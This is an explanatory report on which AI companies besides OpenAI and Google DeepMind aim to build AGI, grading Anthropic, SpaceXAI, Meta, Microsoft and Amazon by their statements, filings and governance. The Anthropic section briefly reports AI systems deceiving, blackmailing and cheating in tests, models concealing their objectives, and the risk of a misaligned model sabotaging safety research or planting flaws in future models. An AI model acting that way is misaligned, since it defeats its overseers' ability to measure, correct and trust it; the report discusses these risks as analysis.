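# Which AI labs besides OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build artificial general intelligence, in the West, China and elsewhere

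## What counts as targeting AGI

Besides OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the US organisations that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), under that name or another, include Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Safe Superintelligence. Those in China include DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun, Alibaba and ByteDance.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at those tasks. A program that does only one thing well, such as a chess engine, is neither. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the best current capability, or has the money and staff to do so. Some of these labs keep their models' parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training, private and sell access to the models. Others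 release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Labs of both kinds say they want AGI, so whether a lab releases its parameters doesn't show whether it is pursuing AGI.

### One word, several targets

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007) recounts that most AI researchers had turned from thinking machines to special-purpose programs by the 1980s. In the early 2000s, a small group who still wanted to build thinking machines added "general" to "artificial intelligence" to set their work apart. Ben Goertzel, one of that group, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines in those days was considered "a nutcase".

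Companies took up the word later and gave it their own content. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes it a matter of jobs. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a six-level scale in 2023, running from no AI through "emerging" to "superhuman" AGI. On that scale ChatGPT already qualified as emerging AGI by 2024, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

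In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten equally weighted abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of ability tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

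Which labs count as targeting AGI depends on the definition one picks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because one could ask them to do almost anything, even if they did it badly. By that definition, every company that has trained a chatbot has already built AGI, so it is no longer a goal. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once took AGI to mean a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. That would include any business aiming to make that much, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone makes billions without being intelligent. They also define "replacement AI", which does almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. If that were the target, robot makers would join the list, and labs that work only with text and images would look less like candidates.

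Much of the confusion comes from conflating generality with level of ability, which Musser separates. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow domain, while the early language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" to mean a system that is both general and better than any human, which the field's founders would have called superintelligence.

Testing cannot settle the matter either. When OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a threshold, and no test of AGI is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software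 that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive to differing definitions. Disagreement over who is trying to build it has the same cause. This report uses AGI to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and it notes a lab's own definition wherever the lab has one.

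### How earlier surveys decided

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, made the first counts of AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects, most of them in universities or companies and most in the United States. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, with a presence in 37 countries. Five were based in China, including the research arms of Baidu and Tencent and two projects of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

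The count rose from 45 to 72 mostly because the institute searched more widely. For 2020 it also searched Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, where programmers share code. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the wider search to 2017, they found 70 projects. They used public information and searched mainly in English, so they probably missed more projects in China than elsewhere, and they treat 72 as a lower bound.

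They defined AGI loosely, as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, even if it doesn't match people. The definition included brain simulation, so the four largest projects of 2020 were OpenAI, DeepMind and two neuroscience efforts in Lausanne. A project qualified if it had shown some activity in the previous three years and either called itself an AGI project or did research towards something that counts as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence.

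Fitzgerald and colleagues narrowed their survey considerably by leaving out projects that did only deep learning, unless those projects said explicitly that they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, trains large artificial neural networks on data. Researchers disagreed about whether it could ever lead to AGI. There were also far too many deep-learning groups to examine individually, and including them all would not have shown which ones were aiming for AGI.

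The institute left Alibaba, Amazon and Apple off the list because it found no sign that they were working on AGI, though it noted that Apple is secretive. It excluded Google Brain, then a separate research group from DeepMind, as "not sufficiently focused on AGI". It also excluded Salesforce's AI project, whose chief scientist reportedly hoped to build AGI, because it found no research toward that goal. A separate appendix lists projects that claimed to be AGI projects but had almost no AGI work to show, including a checkers program tagged AGI on GitHub and a library for handling dates and times.

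In 2020 the deep-learning exception filtered out irrelevant projects. Today it would apply to the very companies in question, because nearly every large AI developer uses deep learning to train general-purpose models. Whether a company counted would then depend on whether it uses the term AGI, which may have little to do with its underlying work. Alibaba, for example, was absent in 2020, but Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, included it in a list he drew up around early 2025, based on one sentence from its chief executive.

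Aguirre lists eight companies that, according to the heading, have all explicitly stated, in public or in reply to a questionnaire from the institute, that they intend to develop AGI. Anthropic is one of them, but Aguirre writes in its entry that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term, talks of "powerful AI" instead and had not explicitly said that he wants to build it. Anthropic clearly belongs on the list even though it doesn't meet the criterion, which is a good reason to change the criterion.

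Wang's guide to the field uses different criteria. A project must be clearly oriented to AGI, still active and described in ample technical publications. A single entry, ChatGPT, represents all large language models. This approach suits a guide to techniques, but it doesn't help distinguish one company from another, and the publication requirement would exclude any lab that keeps its methods secret.

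### Four grades of aim

The first condition is that an organisation must be a frontier lab, which excludes the checkers program and the brain simulations. Frontier labs relate to the goal of building AGI in one of four ways.

| Grade | Test | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | The organisation or its head says in so many words that it is trying to build AGI or superintelligence | A forecast that AGI is near; a remark by an investor or a junior researcher |
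| Equivalent aim | The organisation avoids the word AGI but describes the same kind of system as its goal | A promise of better models; general ability within one field |
| Inferred aim | No such statement exists, but research, hiring and spending point to the goal | Any one of these alone |
| Disclaimed aim | The organisation builds frontier models but says that AGI is not its goal or not a useful idea | Silence |

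Huang's announcement does not count as a stated aim, because he was judging another company's model and did not say what Nvidia is trying to build.

The equivalent grade needs the most judgement, and Musser's distinction helps. The company has to describe a system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered but left out Covariant, a robotics company that spoke of "universal AI" that would let robots see, reason and act. Covariant would not qualify today either, because this language, though ambitious, is about one field.

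A research unit may be pursuing AGI inside a company that mainly sells advertising or cloud computing. When Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded a project's goals, they counted only what the project and its own people had said, gave most weight to its leaders, and ignored the parent organisation. In any conglomerate, an aim should likewise be attributed only to whoever stated it. Aims also change, so where statements conflict, the latest one counts. OpenAI's original mission, for example, was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but Aguirre notes that later documents describe the company as building it.

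A company that thinks AGI is a silly idea can still train a model much like its rivals' models, and that model's capabilities don't depend on the company's stated aims.

### What counts as evidence

The sources for these grades differ considerably in reliability. The most reliable are founding charters and prospectuses, the legal documents that companies publish before selling shares to the public. Lawyers check a prospectus line by line because false statements in it carry liability. This liability is a weaker check on what a company says about its mission than on what it says about its spending and risks, because a distant ambition is hard to prove false. A charter is reliable for a different reason, which is that staff and directors can hold the company to it.

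The company's website comes next. It is official, but the company can change it at any time, and Fitzgerald and colleagues had to consult the Internet Archive to work out when some projects had become public. A leader's signed essay or interview ranks below the website. These are often franker and explain the reasoning, but they commit only one person, and a Chinese executive's words usually reach English readers in translation.

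Job advertisements rank lower still. They show what a company will pay people to do, but their wording also follows fashion. Leaked and second-hand reports rank last. One example is the $100 billion definition of AGI, which rests on a press report and which Hendrycks and colleagues qualify with "reportedly". This ranking helps decide between sources that disagree, but it doesn't clarify vague wording in a source such as a prospectus.

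Sceptics will say that even the best of these sources proves little, because the term AGI is useful for marketing. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "a very good marketing slogan" in 2024. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reached a similar view after reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI and he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the companies' definitions as political instruments, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes them as fitted to each lab's plans and account of the risks.

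All of that may be true, and it is a reason to write that a lab "says it aims" to build AGI rather than that it "aims" to. But the word has also had legal consequences, whatever anyone privately meant by it, because AGI was for some years a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

A lab may also be pursuing AGI without saying so. Most of the corporate projects in the 2020 survey never named profit as a goal, though presumably many of them wanted it. Six projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, some perhaps by design, and Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed that about as many had no public presence in 2020. Twenty years ago, a researcher might have kept quiet about AGI to avoid ridicule. A company today may do so because it fears regulators, or because its customers want software and aren't interested in predictions about the future.

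A company's conduct helps to identify both empty claims and unstated aims, but it is much better for identifying empty claims. If a company announces that it is building AGI but trains no general-purpose model, buys few chips and employs a handful of people, the claim can be set aside. An unstated aim is harder to infer, because a profitable coding assistant takes largely the same chips and engineers as AGI would. Stronger evidence comes from choices that a company interested only in product revenue would have less reason to make, such as keeping a large research group with no product to deliver, or pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a possible route to superintelligence. Inferring an aim requires several such signs together, and a plain denial from the company's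 head is enough to put the inference in doubt.

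## Anthropic, which describes the goal without the word AGI

Anthropic avoids the word AGI but has an equivalent aim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a system that would more than qualify as AGI, and the company's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI through its Claude models. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as Revell reported in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026).

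In the mission statement on its website, Anthropic (2026) promises "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier" and says it is dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. A company that made only narrow tools could also say this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, quotes the purpose in the company's certificate of incorporation: "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". That purpose commits Anthropic to building advanced AI, not only to studying its dangers. But the term "advanced AI" is vague, and the detail comes from Amodei.

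### What Amodei means by "powerful AI"

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats a definition of "powerful AI" he first gave in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the earlier essay, he said he avoids "AGI" because he finds the term imprecise and thinks it has picked up too much science fiction and hype. The term is imprecise, since it has so many meanings, but his own summary of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" also sounds like hype.

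The definition has six parts, while OpenAI's charter has only its one phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

| Part | Amodei's "powerful AI" | AGI in OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Better than humans, with no mention of the best ones |
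| Means of acting | Everything a person working remotely has (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet), and more skill with it than the most capable people | Not specified |
| Independence | Takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would | "Highly autonomous" |
| Body | None, though it can control robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer | Not specified |
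| Copies and speed | Millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Not specified |
| Teamwork | Copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do | Not specified |

The figure of millions of copies is possible because training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run many copies at once. Amodei expected the largest clusters to be big enough to run millions by about 2027. He thought the system would probably resemble today's language models, but that it might combine several models or be trained differently.

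OpenAI defines its goal by the work a system can do, while Amodei focuses on intellect, so a system could meet one definition and not the other. Software that did most office and sales work better than the people now doing it might satisfy OpenAI's charter without approaching the intellect of a Nobel-winning biologist. Conversely, a datacenter full of geniuses might not meet the charter's definition until it had enough robots to control, because a great deal of valuable work is manual.

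Anthropic avoids the term AGI, but its goal is more ambitious than AGI. The "powerful AI" it describes would do far more than match people, and its speed and the number of copies running at once would put it closer to superintelligence.

As Aguirre noted, predicting powerful AI is different from saying that one wants to build it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sees a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few, but he makes this forecast as the head of a company that is helping to build it. He says AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, that this is substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models, and that in as little as one to two years a generation of AI might build its successor without human help.

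### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than an essay, and its most revealing passages are about recursive self-improvement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop" and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

*When AI builds itself* describes five stages in how Anthropic develops AI, ending with "Closing the loop". At first, the company's staff wrote all the code. Then they pasted in snippets from chatbots, and later coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Agents now also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, which Anthropic dates "20XX?", agents would build and train new models, so that Claude would continuously improve itself. Anthropic adds that this is not inevitable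 and might increase the risk of humans losing control. The page only forecasts this stage, but if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, investors were investing in a plan to reach it.

The plan is well under way. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but this is a poor measure of progress because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody needs. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in November 2026 that the rate of progress in AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) cautions that Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the important data points, and that a company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to accelerate.

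Anthropic made a similar statement on 2 November in an amendment to the prospectus, a document whose contents it is legally liable for. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

About 90 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without proper safeguards, could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the company is playing the danger down. He points out that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, writing that concerns "have been raised"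 without quite saying that it shares them. Amodei has been blunter elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

General warnings of this kind are weak evidence of what a company believes, because lawyers add them to protect it from lawsuits. Anthropic's more specific statements about the risks of its plan to close the loop are harder to dismiss. It says that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, and that a misaligned model, one that pursues something other than what its developers intended, could undermine that work or plant flaws in the training of future models. Nolan also reports Anthropic's statement that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

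The cover pages of the prospectus, where Anthropic states its purpose, contain neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". The passages that ABC News and Nolan quote from the rest don't contain either word, and instead use the phrases "advanced AI systems" and, of intelligence, something "humans can build". The words may well appear elsewhere in the 300 pages, but a passing mention in a list of risks would not change Anthropic's grade much because it is not a statement of purpose.

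### The case for building what you fear

Anthropic has called its position a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, it argues, safety-minded developers should be at the frontier and not leave it to others. The full argument has six premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI fairly soon, whatever Anthropic does. Amodei relies on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add compute and training tasks. He also argues that if one company stopped, others would get there nearly as fast.
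2. The outcome is still open. Amodei rejects the view that AI can't turn on people because developers train it to obey, and he equally rejects the view that training will inevitably make it seek power. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.
3. Researchers need the most capable models in order to learn how to make them safe. Amodei distrusts arguments from first principles, and he says that people who don't build AI every day badly misjudge how often a neat story about it turns out wrong.
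4. A leading lab has influence. It can take precautions voluntarily, encourage rivals to copy them, and speak to governments with some authority.
5. Staying in the lead requires enormous amounts of compute, so the lab has to raise money and sell products.
6. The good that a careful lab does at the frontier outweighs the harm of adding another strong competitor.

The argument fails without its last premise, which is also the hardest to test because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. The claim that somebody will build powerful AI anyway is easier to accept, since many other labs say they are trying. But each of those labs can make the same claim by pointing to Anthropic, and the claim becomes truer as more labs act on it.

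The need for access to capable models is the most persuasive of the six. Amodei lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that researchers have seen in AI systems, some of them in tests of Anthropic's own models, and these are difficult to study without access to such models. But Anthropic admits that it may become worse at measuring alignment, so the research might not keep pace with the models.

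### Objections and replies

Critics mainly say that Anthropic speeds up the race it warns about. The day before the company's shares began trading, a group including the psychologist Steven Pinker and several Nobel laureates called on people to reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) sets out the statement and the case behind it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that recursive self-improvement is their "competitive advantage". The institute also cites a leaked 2023 pitch to investors in which the company promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching".

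The institute campaigns against this kind of research, and one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded the rival lab xAI, so the criticism doesn't come from neutral observers. But the pitch and the prospectus are Anthropic's own documents, and they bear out the charge that it has pursued self-improvement for years. They don't establish that Anthropic is driving other labs to do the same. METR's finding concerns the pace inside Anthropic, and we would need similar measurements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to tell which lab is setting the pace.

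Amodei replies that the whole industry should slow down. In a September 2026 essay, which the Future of Life Institute quotes against him, he wrote that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to control AI and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would not slow down alone. That position is consistent with pursuing recursive self-improvement if stopping alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead. Aguirre, the institute's president, concludes instead that Anthropic should stop now and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Both sides see the danger and the value of a general slowdown, but they disagree about whether one company's restraint would change what the others do, and neither has much evidence.

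A second criticism is that commercial pressure will weaken whatever caution the company started with. Anthropic partly concedes this. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes its statement that dealing with AI's wider effects on society partly conflicts with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company". The pressure is considerable because the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. The institute says the company's caution has already weakened, and its main example is that Anthropic abandoned a promise in its safety policy to pause unsafe development.

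Anthropic will, however, give up business over some limits. Nolan recounts that it refused to give the US government the right to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company was still fighting the consequences in court when it filed its prospectus. But those limits concern what customers may do with a model, and building the next model more slowly would cost Anthropic far more.

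### Who can change the goal

To counter commercial pressure, Anthropic has an unusual corporate structure. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic explains in its prospectus that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. This legally allows directors to put caution ahead of profit but doesn't require them to, because the law doesn't set how much weight each interest should get.

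The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of those directors and can remove them, through a special class of shares that carries no right to profits and no vote on other general stockholder matters. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent, to have no financial stake in the company, and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise.

The founders control the vote on those other matters. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and five other co-founders control a company that owns a single special share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors, even if the public buys every ordinary share. The same terms appear in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed two days before it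 listed.

Under Delaware's default rules, a board proposes a change to the certificate of incorporation and stockholders approve it by majority vote. Rewriting Anthropic's legal purpose would therefore normally require the approval of both the board, where the Trust's appointees hold a majority, and the founders, as stockholders. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

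The term "advanced AI" covers Amodei's "country of geniuses" as well as weaker or stronger systems. Amodei and the board could therefore drop powerful AI as a target, or aim well beyond it, without amending anything or asking stockholders.

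## SpaceXAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Amodei avoids the word AGI, but three larger companies freely use it or "superintelligence". Elon Musk said in 2023 that his company xAI, now SpaceXAI, would build AGI. Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is building "personal superintelligence", and Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building "humanist superintelligence". Amazon is harder to classify because it has had a division named AGI since 2023, but its executives describe the work as serving customers.

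| Company | Wording of the goal | Who and when | Unit | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | To "build a good AGI" that would try to understand the universe | Elon Musk, July 2023 | SpaceX's AI segment | Stated |
| Meta | "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | Mark Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Stated |
| Microsoft | "humanist superintelligence" | Mustafa Suleyman, November 2025 | MAI Superintelligence Team | Stated, but only by the AI division |
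| Amazon | None | Nobody | Frontier Model Research, within the AGI organisation | Inferred, weakly |

### SpaceXAI

Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe". That goal alone doesn't show that the company aims to build AGI, but within days Musk said in a live audio discussion on Twitter that xAI's goal was to build a good AGI, whose purpose would be to understand the universe.

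He also presented this as a safety plan, arguing that an AI made as curious as possible would want to keep humanity around because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. But an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists sometimes harm the mice they study.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June, raising $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus from 1 June, repeats xAI's founding goal almost word for word as one of three parts of SpaceX's mission, alongside making life multiplanetary and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". The company calls its Grok models "truth-seeking", meaning that they pursue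 objective truth using evidence, logic and first principles. The mission statement doesn't mention AGI, and the prospectus's glossary doesn't define it.

SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, which Musk also runs, are developing a platform called Macrohard, which SpaceX says will emulate digital workflows and "create a fully AI-operated software company". SpaceX also estimates that its potential markets outside China and Russia are worth $28.5 trillion a year, including $22.7 trillion for business applications of AI. For comparison, the US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. A market for business software could only be that large if the software did much of the work that people are now paid to do. These estimates are better evidence of SpaceX's ambitions than of its prospects, and the company itself cautions investors against giving such estimates undue weight.

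SpaceX's pitch to investors depended heavily on AI. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* counts AI in seven of the company's twelve growth strategies, although AI brought in only 6.7% of revenue in 2025, excluding advertising on the social network X.

Musk often forecasts AGI, and the dates he gives have changed. In March 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he expected this by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. In October 2025 he put the chance that Grok 5, a model his company was planning, would achieve AGI at 10% and rising. A forecast isn't an aim, but this one comes close, because he evidently thinks of AGI as something his company might release.

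Ten months later the company's flagship was Grok 4.6, still a version of Grok 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Its predecessor, Grok 4.5, came out in July and was the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Musk said Grok 4.5 was based on a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model then running on X. He also promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026).

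SpaceXAI's aim counts as stated because Musk, its head, said explicitly in 2023 that the company was trying to build AGI. He said so in an audio stream before SpaceX owned the company, and the prospectus is later and arguably more reliable. But the later statement takes precedence only where the two conflict, and these don't, since the prospectus describes the same project in vaguer terms. Without the 2023 remark, the aim would still be graded as equivalent, given the plans for Macrohard and the size of the market SpaceX hopes to serve.

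A better reason for doubt is how much of this depends on Musk. Bloomberg Government reports that a shareholder group complained to the US financial regulator that the prospectus didn't mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger, so many of the people who signed up to the original goal have gone. SpaceX has also agreed to let Anthropic use some of its computing capacity. Morningstar considers this a good way to make money from idle chips, but a company determined to reach AGI first would presumably use them itself. SpaceX also has no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Musk's special shares carry ten votes each, which lets him decide any shareholder vote, so he can change the goal whenever he likes.

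### Meta

Meta's position on AGI has changed more than that of the other three. For about a decade its best-known AI researcher was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who often said that there is no such thing as AGI. He argued that human intelligence is specialised rather than general, because people are good at what evolution and their upbringing prepared them for and bad at much else. He also thought that large language models would never reach human level, however large they became.

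LeCun wanted to build what he called human-level AI, though he doubted the term "artificial general intelligence" and the method for pursuing it. In 2022 he published a design for a machine that would learn how the world works by observing it. It would have been reasonable then to grade his laboratory as having an "equivalent aim".

Zuckerberg adopted the term in January 2024, when he said that Meta's long-term vision was to build general intelligence, release it openly where responsible, and let everyone benefit. His reason was that Meta had concluded that the assistants and other products it wanted to build needed the full range of mental abilities, including reasoning and planning. He also admitted that he had no short definition of general intelligence.

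In June 2025 Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge. In a public letter in July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". LeCun left at the end of the year to found his own company.

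It is less clear what "personal" adds. Zuckerberg says others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, and then have humanity live on a dole of its output. Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence to pursue whatever that person values. He imagines it helping people create things, have adventures and be better friends, and expects them to use it through devices such as smart glasses.

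This describes who would use the system and what for, but it doesn't limit what the system could do. A superintelligence that helps someone be a better friend could also do that person's job, and an employer could presumably rent one to do it. So Meta differs from the rest of the industry in how it would distribute the technology, and it's hard to see how it could maintain that difference once the technology existed.

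Meta has a stated aim, because Zuckerberg wrote about self-improving systems and then reorganised the company and hired expensively to match. If he had written only about friendship and adventures, his phrase "personal superintelligence" would fall short of even the equivalent grade. A sceptic could then fairly call it a grand name for a good assistant, which a company that makes its money from advertising has obvious reasons to want in everybody's glasses.

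Meta's stated goal did not change in 2026. In January, Zuckerberg told investors that he looked forward to advancing personal superintelligence that year. In April, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from the new labs, as a step towards that goal. Its commitment to openness has weakened, however. Zuckerberg warned in his 2025 letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and Muse Spark was closed at first. An open-weight version now exists. When Amazon compared that version with Amazon's own and other models in December 2026, it scored 56.6% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2%.

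Like Musk, Zuckerberg controls a majority of his company's votes, so his statements are unusually good evidence of Meta's goal. For the same reason, that goal could change again as quickly as it did between 2023 and 2025.

### Microsoft

Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs the Microsoft AI division, announced its superintelligence team on 6 November 2025. He leads the team, and Karén Simonyan, the division's chief scientist, joined it with other senior researchers, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). On the team's page, Suleyman (2025) defines humanist superintelligence as "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity".

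Most of that definition is about control, and any lab could agree to it, including those Suleyman means to criticise. Microsoft differs in the limits he puts on the system. One is that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability, as Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. Suleyman told him that accelerating regardless of the consequences "would just be a crazy suicide mission". This leaves unclear how much capability Microsoft would give up, or what it would do if a competitor gave up none.

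The other limit is on breadth. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argues that developers should build "domain-specific superintelligence" rather than a system that can endlessly improve itself and run away towards whatever purpose it arrives at. Medicine is one of the domains he favours most.

Taken literally, this would remove Microsoft from the list. An AI that surpassed every doctor at diagnosis but could do nothing else would be closer to a chess engine than to superintelligence. General ability within one field isn't enough for the equivalent grade either.

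Suleyman probably does not mean it so literally, though. His team's mission is to build "the safest, most capable systems", and it hires for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of general data. Developers usually make a medical model by training a general one further. If Microsoft does the same, it would need something close to AGI before it could specialise. The limit would then apply to what Microsoft released or how much freedom it gave the system, so the company could keep to the limit and still have built what the limit was supposed to avoid.

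### The contract that defined AGI

Microsoft came late to this goal partly because it had signed away the right to pursue it. Starting in 2019, it invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for a licence to use only the technology OpenAI built before reaching AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that point had come, going by the charter's phrase about economically valuable work.

The clause was originally meant to keep one company from controlling a technology that was supposed to benefit everyone. It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, with only a vague phrase to settle the argument. That helps explain why the companies reportedly defined AGI as $100 billion in profit. The definition was useless as a description of intelligence, but they were using it to divide up property, and accountants can check a profit. Because OpenAI was losing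 money, such a high threshold would also have protected Microsoft's licence for years.

According to Fortune (2025), the contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train, measured in arithmetic operations. Suleyman told the magazine that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

The two companies rewrote these terms in October 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s vision for Humanist superintelligence* describes the main changes.

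| Question | Earlier terms | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI? | OpenAI's board | An independent panel of experts has to verify OpenAI's claim |
| What happens to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products? | They exclude AGI | They last until 2032 and include models built after AGI |
| May Microsoft pursue AGI itself? | No, and a cap limits the size of its models | Yes, alone or with other partners |

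AGI still had some contractual consequences, such as ending OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 the companies amended the contract again, and those payments now run until 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves. A declaration of AGI might once have led the two companies to court, but it would now change very little between them.

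Suleyman announced his team nine days after the October deal. The deal is better evidence than his essays that Microsoft aims to build AGI, because companies don't usually bargain for permission to do something they have no interest in doing. It isn't conclusive, since any company would want to remove a cap on its own research, and Microsoft also needed protection in case OpenAI became a competitor.

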